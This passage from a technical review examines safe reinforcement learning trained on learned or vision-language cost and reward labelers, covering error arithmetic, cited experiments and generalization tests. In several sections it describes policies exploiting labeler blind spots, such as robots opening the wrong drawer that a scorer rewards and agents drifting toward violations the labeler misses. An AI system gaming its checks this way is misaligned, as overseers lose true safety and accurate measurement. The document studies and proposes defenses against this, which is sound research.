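A cost labeler can miss a violation or flag a harmless step. If each kind of mistake is equally likely everywhere, simple algebra shows what it does to a policy trained under a budget. Suppose an episode has $T$ steps, of which $V$ break the rule. The labeler flags a violation with probability $r$, its recall, and a harmless step with probability $f$, its false-alarm rate. The expected predicted cost is

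$$rV+f(T-V)=(r-f)V+fT$$

Training keeps this total within the budget $H$. As long as $r$ is larger than $f$, the true number of violations is therefore limited to

$$V\le\frac{H-fT}{r-f}$$

The table applies this to a budget of 5 and an episode of 300 steps, the maximum length in Lou and colleagues' grid:

| Recall | False-alarm rate | True violations allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5 |
| 98% | 1% | 2.1 |
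| 50% | 0% | 10 |
| 60% | 0.68% | 5 |
| 98% | 2% | No policy can comply |

In the second row, about three false alarms per episode use up most of the budget, so the policy has to be more cautious than the rule requires. In the third row, the policy breaks the rule ten times, but the training curve omits five of those violations and shows a cost of 5, exactly on budget. In the fourth row, the two kinds of error cancel out, so a labeler that misses 40% of violations still enforces the right total.

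In the last row, even a perfectly behaved agent has a predicted cost of 6, so the multiplier keeps rising. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) show what an excessive multiplier can do to teams of agents trained to fight StarCraft battles, where each lost unit counts as a cost. When cost weighed five times as much as reward, the agents avoided combat and won no battles.

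An agent can sometimes stay within its cost budget despite false alarms by finishing early. Lou and colleagues' grid episodes end once the agent has all three objects, and a 2% false-alarm rate takes 250 steps to use up the budget of 5. Their robot episodes always last 1,000 steps, so with the same budget the false-alarm rate would have to stay below 0.5%.

A budget of zero, the natural reading of "stay off the lava", is the extreme case. Any false alarms make it impossible to meet. Random misses don't loosen the limit, because some of a policy's violations will still be labeled, so only a policy with no violations has an expected cost of zero.

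The labeler's precision also falls as the policy improves. A labeler with 98% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate has 92% precision when the agent breaks the rule 30 times in 300 steps. When the agent breaks it 2.1 times in 300 steps, the same labeler's precision is about 40%. A precision near 90%, like the one Lou and colleagues measured, therefore depends on both the labeler and the steps it was tested on.

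### Safer than with true costs

Lou and colleagues suggest that predicted costs sometimes led to safer policies than true costs because the labeler flagged steps that were risky but allowed, like walking along the edge of a cliff.

False alarms could have this effect even if they had nothing to do with risk. In the second row of the table, they tighten the budget from 5 to 2.1, the same limit a policy would face if it were trained on true costs with a budget of 2.1. Lou and colleagues used the same default settings for both kinds of cost, so their comparison can't show whether the effect came from a more useful signal or a stricter budget.

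Their explanation holds only if the false alarms cluster near hazards. An agent can avoid these alarms by keeping its distance from hazards, which gives it a safety margin. On an open grid, the detour may be short. In the longpath layout, however, lava surrounds the only safe path, so a labeler that flagged every step next to lava would penalize the whole route. Counting false alarms near hazards and far from them would test the explanation.

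### A model that could be replaced by a smaller budget

Tetteh and Fleming proved a more general version of this result in their October audit. Suppose that training adds a model's score $u$, multiplied by a positive weight $b$, to the true cost $c$. Suppose also that the average score is a linear function of the average true cost, $\mathbb{E}(u)=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}(c)+\beta$, with the same constants for every policy. Then, provided $1+b\alpha$ is positive,

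$$\mathbb{E}(c)+b\,\mathbb{E}(u)\le H\quad\text{means the same as}\quad \mathbb{E}(c)\le\frac{H-b\beta}{1+b\alpha}$$

With $H=25$, $b=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=4$, the new limit is 14. The designer could have dropped the model and set the budget to 14. A labeler with fixed error rates behaves similarly, because its predicted cost is a linear function of the number of violations.

Tetteh and Fleming present this as a risk for methods that, like their own VLM-Safe-RL, average a score before using it to update the multiplier. With VLM-Safe-RL's settings, an average danger score of 0.60 would lower the limit from 25 steps of contact per episode to only 24.97.

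The audit did not test whether the linear relation holds for any real score. Even where it does hold, the theorem covers only which policies are within the limit and which of them is best. Costs attached to individual steps can still affect how quickly a policy learns.

### When the policy changes the error rate

The relation between labeled and true cost has to hold for every policy, but training favors policies for which it fails. Suppose a camera-based labeler flags 98% of steps on brightly lit lava but only 10% of steps on shaded lava. If an untrained agent takes nine tenths of its lava steps in the light, the labeler's measured recall is 89%. A budget of 5 flagged steps allows about five steps on lit lava or 50 on shaded lava. If two routes earn the same reward and have the same number of lava steps, the shaded route gets about a tenth of the penalty. Training therefore shifts the agent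 toward shaded lava, and recall falls toward 10%.

Shmueli and Shperberg give a worked example of a complete blind spot. An agent chooses once between a safe action, with no reward and no cost, and an unsafe one, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The budget is zero, but the cost model predicts zero for both actions. The unsafe action's training score is then

$$1-\lambda\times0=1$$

for every multiplier $\lambda$, and the safe action's score is 0, so the agent always chooses the unsafe one. If true costs drive the multiplier, it grows forever without changing the choice. In Lou and colleagues' system, the predicted cost also drives the multiplier, so even this warning would be missing.

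Using true costs to set the multiplier corrects labeling errors that are the same everywhere. If a labeler misses half of all violations at random, the multiplier can settle at twice its usual value and bring the true cost down to the limit. Shmueli and Shperberg chose true costs partly for this reason. But a larger multiplier has no effect where the predicted cost is zero, so the labeler's recall matters most in the states that the trained policy visits.

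### Policies that found the errors

The clearest experiments involve models that supply rewards instead of costs. Wrongly rewarding a failure has a similar effect to missing a violation, because both make the agent's behavior score better than it should.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, using a vision-language model to detect success. The model often labeled the task successful too early, for example while the robot was still picking up the nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot did not complete the task in any of five runs.

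That failure is easy to detect by checking the true success rate. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found one that this check misses. Their robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a model called Robometer scored it from camera frames and the instruction. The table shows how training changed the share of attempts that succeeded and the share that failed by opening the drawer above, in percentage points:

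| Source of reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another scoring model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer also looked accurate before it was used for training. It scored a success above a failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time. The overall figure was high because in most failures the robot barely moved anything, which made them easy to recognize. The effect carried over to a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials after training with Robometer and 10% after training on the simulator's reward.

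Luo and colleagues' explanation is that, under gentle training, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. Before training, wrong-drawer attempts averaged 0.61 and successes 0.64, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, so both became more common. On a stacking task, the researchers used this rule to predict which of three arrangements would cause trouble. In the arrangement they picked, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block rose from 20% to 69%, while in the other two it fell to zero.

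The same arithmetic applies to costs. Suppose a key worth 3 points lies behind one step of lava, and the cost multiplier is 4. A crossing scores −1 if the labeler flags it and 3 if the labeler misses it, while staying away scores 0. If half of the attempts are flagged crossings and a tenth are missed ones, the average score is −0.2, so a missed crossing scores 3.2 points above average. Doubling the multiplier raises this difference to 5.2. A higher multiplier discourages the violations that the labeler catches, but it also reinforces the missed ones more strongly.

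Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, provide evidence from learned costs. Their cost models learned from comparisons between pairs of trajectories and from labels saying whether each trajectory was safe. The policies then trained on the predicted costs, and the researchers measured the true ones:

| Cost used in training | Goal task: reward | Goal task: true cost (limit 20) | Button task: reward | Button task: true cost (limit 40) |
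|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 23.50 | 20.70 | 8.96 | 38.25 |
| Standard comparison model | 24.26 | 26.97 | 9.01 | 50.78 |
| RLSF | 5.78 | 8.20 | −2.01 | 4.26 |
| PbCRL, the new method | 23.41 | 18.50 | 8.73 | 37.51 |

The standard model produced policies that met the learned limit but violated the true one. RLSF, an earlier method, probably overestimated costs, and its policies were safe but achieved little.

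Li and colleagues attribute the standard model's error to rare episodes with very high costs, in which one collision leads to others. Comparisons teach a model which episode is worse, but not by how much. If nine episodes each have a cost of 10 and a tenth has a cost of 150, the average is 24, above a limit of 20. A model that ranks all ten correctly but estimates the worst at 60 gives an average of 15, so the policy appears to comply.

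### Relabeling, caution and a second rendering

PbCRL raises the predicted cost of unsafe trajectories by training the model to place them a set distance above the limit. It also collects new labels while the policy trains, because the policy gradually moves into states that the original data doesn't cover. On the Goal task, the new labels reduced the true cost from 22.70 to 18.50, while reward fell slightly, from 24.79 to 23.41. Giving the standard model a stricter limit also lowered the true cost, but with a worse balance between cost and reward. The experiments used labels that were assumed to contain no mistakes.

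Gelo and colleagues tested bad labels in their highway driving task. They shifted the point where a supervisor had stopped each unsafe recording by up to 15 steps, and in a separate test they flipped 20% of the safe and unsafe labels. They kept the budget at the value chosen for clean labels. Violation rates changed less with their method, which spreads each label over the earlier steps, than with raw labels or a classifier's costs. These errors were random, so the tests don't cover a labeler that always misses the same kind of violation.

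Another form of caution is to use several models together. In PROCO, Xue and colleagues mark an imagined step as unsafe if any of five movement models predicts an unsafe next state. If each model missed a violation 20% of the time and the errors were independent, all five would miss it only 0.03% of the time. But if each also had a 2% false-alarm rate, the combined rate would be nearly 10%. The five models learn from the same recordings, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. All five will also miss any hazard that the cost function doesn't recognize.

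PROCO's combination of caution and checks also made two other offline methods, LSPC and CAPS, safer, with a similar loss of reward. The average cost score fell from 6.99 to 1.44 for LSPC and from 4.96 to 0.69 for CAPS, while reward fell from 0.38 to 0.19 for LSPC and to 0.11 for CAPS. Xue and colleagues also compared PROCO with a system trained on many unsafe examples, and PROCO almost never classified a state as safe when that system classified it as unsafe.

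Methods can also build caution into their estimates of future cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) attributes many violations during training to cost critics whose estimates are too low, and its correction significantly reduced those violations. The method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses a pessimistic estimate and switches to a known safe policy when the remaining cost budget may not be enough. Both methods rely on the cost labels they receive, so they would still miss violations that the labeler fails to recognize.

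Gumbsch and colleagues corrected their judge by rewriting its instructions. They labeled three to ten demonstrations and had a second model propose new wordings. The search gave false successes 100 times the weight of missed successes. This improved policy learning in simulation and worked on a real robot that put a lid on a pot. The search sometimes got stuck on instructions that made the judge reject everything, so they repeated it from different starting points. A similar search for a cost labeler would have to put most of the weight on missed violations, and it could get stuck on instructions that make the labeler flag every step.

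Luo and colleagues removed the source of the false reward instead. After each attempt, they moved every object that the instruction didn't name back to its starting position in the simulator, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new images. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer then appeared to have done nothing. Wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points. In the stacking task, wrong-block stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the images again without moving the objects back did not help, and training more gently only slowed the growth of wrong-object failures.

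Unlike the method itself, the paper's test for finding the problem in advance doesn't need a simulator. It requires labels for 120 to 512 attempts by the untrained policy, compared with 5,040 attempts in one training run, and it was correct in all nine of the paper's studies. A developer could test a cost labeler the same way by checking whether the violations the labeler misses score above average. However, the sample would include only violations that the starting policy already commits, and training can produce new ones.

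## Have later systems been tested on generalization as strictly as the first ones?

The main systems that followed HazardWorld have mostly been tested less strictly. Its 2021 test covered new sentences, new maps, a changed reward and several rules at once. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) goes further in one respect, because it tested robots on objects that were missing from training. The table shows what was new at test time. A dash means the researchers report no such test, and "random" means they placed hazards at random but describe no separate set of test maps.

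| System | Wording | Layout | Reward | Several rules at once | Hazard | Rule type | Camera view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Lou and colleagues | – | Random | – | – | – | – | – |
| Dong and colleagues | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Encoder only | Random | – | – | – | – | – |
| Tabbara and colleagues | Object names | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |

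The last two columns are empty. The camera column matters for systems that use images, because Tetteh and Fleming found that CLIP's safety score could lose its signal when they rendered the same moments from another viewpoint.

### Familiar sentences

Lou and colleagues gave each task 20 sentences and sampled one for each episode. They do not mention setting any aside for testing. POLCO's developers did test their system on 197 unseen sentences, yet Lou and colleagues call its interpreter "incapable of handling free-form or new natural language constraints".

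The missing split also affects how to interpret their labeler's accuracy. Twenty sentences form 190 pairs, and the researchers fine-tuned their encoder on 1,280 sampled pairs. If those samples came from the same 20 sentences, the encoder was trained on each pair six or seven times on average. The 98.0% recall would then apply to sentences used in training, and the 86.6% measured before fine-tuning would be a more cautious estimate of recall on new sentences.

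Dong and colleagues did hold out test data for TTCT, their labeler for whole trajectories, but they split the data by rule-trajectory pair instead of by sentence, putting a random 80% of the pairs into training. If a rule occurs in five pairs, the chance that all five end up in the test set is $0.2^5$, or 0.03%, so nearly every test sentence had probably occurred in training too. Parts of the same trajectory could also be in both sets, since one trajectory can break several rules. TTCT's high accuracy therefore shows mainly that it can match familiar rules with new combinations of events.

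Policies trained on TTCT's costs also had the fewest violations for each of three rule types, but TTCT's training had included all three.

### A wall of familiar lava

Dong and colleagues tested transfer by using the TTCT model trained on HazardWorld, without further training, in another grid environment called LavaWall. There, the agent has to reach a reward on the other side of a lava wall with one opening. A policy trained in LavaWall on TTCT's costs broke the rules about as rarely as one trained on the true costs.

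Lava was already one of HazardWorld's three hazards, so LavaWall changed the arrangement of the hazards and not their type, although the paper describes them as different. TTCT could run there unchanged only because the observations had a format it could process, so a lava cell was probably encoded the same way in both environments. The result is evidence that TTCT doesn't depend on one arrangement of hazards, but it doesn't show much about how TTCT would handle a hazard it has never encountered.

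The comparison also tests the labeler only indirectly. Dong and colleagues report the policies' rewards and violations in LavaWall, but not how many violations TTCT detected there. Because they trained a new policy in LavaWall, the test doesn't show whether an existing policy would have handled the wall.

### What the second sentence set shows

In the 2024 version of the SMALL paper, Wang and colleagues concluded that their multi-agent system could understand descriptions "never encountered before". They fine-tuned the encoder on one set of sentences and trained the policies with another, so the wording was new to the encoder when policy training began. However, they did not use a separate set of sentences to test the policies.

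It is doubtful that the two sets were even separate. The paper's example of fine-tuning data includes "Robots must steer clear of any blue circles in the area" and "Avoid all objects that resemble blue circular shapes". The list of rules for the robot tasks opens with the same two sentences, each with a warning about collisions added. The example may be only an illustration, but it suggests that the two sets were similar. The list for the grid contains one sentence three times, so a random split could put identical sentences in both sets.

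The 2026 version adds a test of whether SMALL uses the language. When Wang and colleagues replaced the rule's embedding with random numbers, the average cost rose from 5.8 to 34.5. Agents trained without any costs had an average cost of 22.4. They conclude that SMALL's advantage comes from understanding language.

That conclusion is stronger than the test allows. SMALL also uses the rule's embedding to calculate costs, and a random list of numbers usually has near-zero similarity to any description. If the random numbers went into that calculation too, the agents received almost no penalty for breaking the rule. In that case, the test shows that SMALL needs a meaningful embedding, but not that it can distinguish one rule from another. A more informative test would give the agents a rule about green vases instead of blue circles and check whether they avoid the vases.

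The same version includes a new driving environment that is better suited to a strict test. Five learning vehicles share a highway with five others under four rules based on the UK Highway Code. SMALL reduced violations of each rule. Training on three rules and testing on the fourth would show whether SMALL could follow a new one, but the paper doesn't describe such an experiment.

### A moka pot instead of a milk box

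Tabbara and colleagues tested a different kind of system, a safety filter. A filter checks each action that a policy proposes and replaces it if it would probably lead to a violation. This filter receives camera images and a written rule through π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model. It then estimates the smallest safety margin the robot would reach later if it took the proposed action and acted as safely as possible from then on. For the rule "avoid the milk box", the margin is

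$$h=d_{\min}-d_{\text{thresh}}$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the distance between the milk box and the nearest part of the robot or the object it is holding, and $d_{\text{thresh}}$ is the smallest distance allowed. The simulator supplied these distances during training, so the experiment tests whether the filter generalizes, not whether a pretrained model can supply the costs.

The filter trained with a milk box, a wine bottle and a black book. The new objects in the tests were a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box. Each test scene contained two objects, and the rule named only one of them. The robot's controller steered the arm toward the forbidden object in one run and toward the allowed one in another. Without the second run, a filter that avoided every object would appear to understand the rule.

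| Task | Objects | Touched the forbidden object | Touched the allowed object | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a block | Familiar | 26% | 74% | 48 points |
| Placing a block | New | 52% | 60% | 8 points |
| Wiping a table | Familiar | 38% | 56% | 18 points |
| Wiping a table | New | 56% | 70% | 14 points |

The researchers describe this as partial transfer, but very little transferred in the block task. If each percentage comes from 50 scenes, as in the paper's main comparison, a difference of 8 points is only four scenes and could easily be chance. In the wiping task, the filter kept most of its ability to distinguish the objects, but that ability was weaker to begin with.

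It also made the robot much worse at its tasks, even with familiar objects. In the main comparison, it reduced collisions from 76% to 46% of episodes when the robot was placing a block, but successful placements fell from 100% to 40%. When the robot was wiping, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, but the share of dirt removed fell from 62% to 6%.

In a third task, the robot had to stack colored blocks in a given order. With three blocks, it grasped them in the right order in 82% of episodes when two had new colors, about the same as with familiar colors. With four blocks, the rate fell from 64% with familiar colors to 44% with new ones.

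The three-block result may overstate how well the filter used the words in the instruction. The researchers always placed the blocks so that the nearest one was not the one named. One block apparently serves as the base, leaving two to choose from, so a filter that steered the gripper away from the nearest block would pick the right block first. With four blocks, that shortcut would leave two candidates. Running each scene twice, with a different block named each time, would rule out the shortcut.

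Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test new types of rule. Their filter trained with one or two of three objects forbidden at a time, which allows only six rules. Keeping one pair out of training would have tested whether the filter could handle a new combination of familiar prohibitions.

### What does "unseen" mean after pretraining?

A word missing from the training sentences was new to POLCO's interpreter, but pretrained models had already learned the word "lava" before they were used to label a grid. Tabbara and colleagues similarly note that their objects were new to the filter but probably familiar to the pretrained model inside it. They hoped this familiarity would help the filter generalize.

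A system can learn a word from text without learning to recognize what it refers to in a particular environment. In HazardWorld, lava is an orange tile, which the agent receives as a few numbers. TTCT's text encoder, BERT, had already learned the word "lava", but TTCT's trajectory encoder had to learn from HazardWorld which numbers stood for it. Without lava in that training, the trajectory encoder could not have used what BERT had learned about the word to identify lava cells.

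The definition of a violation can also be new. In the robot tasks of Wang and colleagues, two robots "collide" when their centers are less than 1 meter apart, whether or not they touch. In the grid version, two agents collide only if they are in the same cell. The ordinary meaning of "collision" doesn't help a model choose between these definitions. Even a model with a perfect command of English could reasonably classify two small robots 80 centimeters apart as not having collided, which would be an error under the benchmark's definition.

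Pretraining also makes it harder to keep test material out of training. The HazardWorld paper, public since 2020, gives example sentences and explains what they forbid. A developer can remove those sentences from the task's training set, but a current language model may already have learned from them. Newly written rules reduce this problem, and an invented hazard would reduce it further. For example, the developer could tell the system that purple tiles are called "zorb" and then forbid zorb. The system would have to use the definition to label the steps correctly, because it could not have learned the word anywhere else.

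### A test that would settle more

Different kinds of novelty need separate tests. For example, a developer working with the rule "Don't touch lava after you touch grass" could train a labeler three times, leaving out something different each time.

The first version gets no sentences about lava and no labels for it, but it learns other rules about order, such as no water after grass. If it follows the lava rule, it can connect a word from pretraining with something it has not seen in this environment. The second version learns about lava, water and grass but never about order. Success would show that it can apply the word "after" to events without practice. The third learns rules about lava and rules about order, but never the two together, so it only has to combine familiar parts.

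The developer would then score each version on four kinds of episode, before training any policy. A 1 in the table means that the labeler reports a violation:

| How the labeler treats the rule | Grass, then lava | Lava, then grass | Grass, then water | Lava only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the order | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| As "stay off the lava" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| As "no water after grass" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
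| Doesn't recognize lava | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first version would most likely fail as in the last row, and the second by ignoring the order or forbidding all lava. The third might instead use a combination it had practiced, such as water after grass. Overall accuracy would not show these differences. With equal numbers of each episode, a labeler that ignores the order would catch every violation and one that never recognizes lava would catch none, yet both would score 75%.

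Tabbara and colleagues show why it helps to measure a labeler's accuracy before using it. They considered using a vision-language model to judge violations and tested eleven models on 500 images, half of which showed a violation of a written rule. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was the most accurate overall, at 76%, but detected only 56% of the violations. GPT-5.5 detected 53%. Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that Tayal and Nambi used to score danger in ShieldVLA, detected none. Tabbara and colleagues trained their filter on the simulator's distances instead.

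Some of those misses may have occurred because an object counted as disturbed if it had moved from its starting position, which a single image doesn't necessarily show. A test should therefore check that the labeler receives enough information to answer correctly.

If a labeler passes, the next step is to train one policy on its costs and another on equally dense true costs, using the new rule and new maps. The difference in true violations would show how much harm the labeler's errors do. The developer should then score the labeler again on the trained policy's episodes, because the policy may have learned to commit violations the labeler misses. A separate test, with no further training, is needed to show whether a policy trained under other rules can obey the new sentence immediately.

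Much of the material for such tests already exists. Dong and colleagues wrote code to check every one of their more than 200 rules, so they could hold out, say, all the rules about health points and still know the correct answers. *SCERL* (2022) provides 20 text-based games about physical safety, records violations, and can generate more games with different types and levels of danger. Its observations are already in words, so a camera or a badly written descriptor can't be the cause when a labeler fails.

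To test a system that infers the rule from demonstrations, the developer would have to hold out demonstrations as well as sentences from training. If every training demonstration avoids the kitchen, for example, the system might infer "stay out of the kitchen" when the real danger is the stove. Moving the stove to another room would show which rule it had learned.
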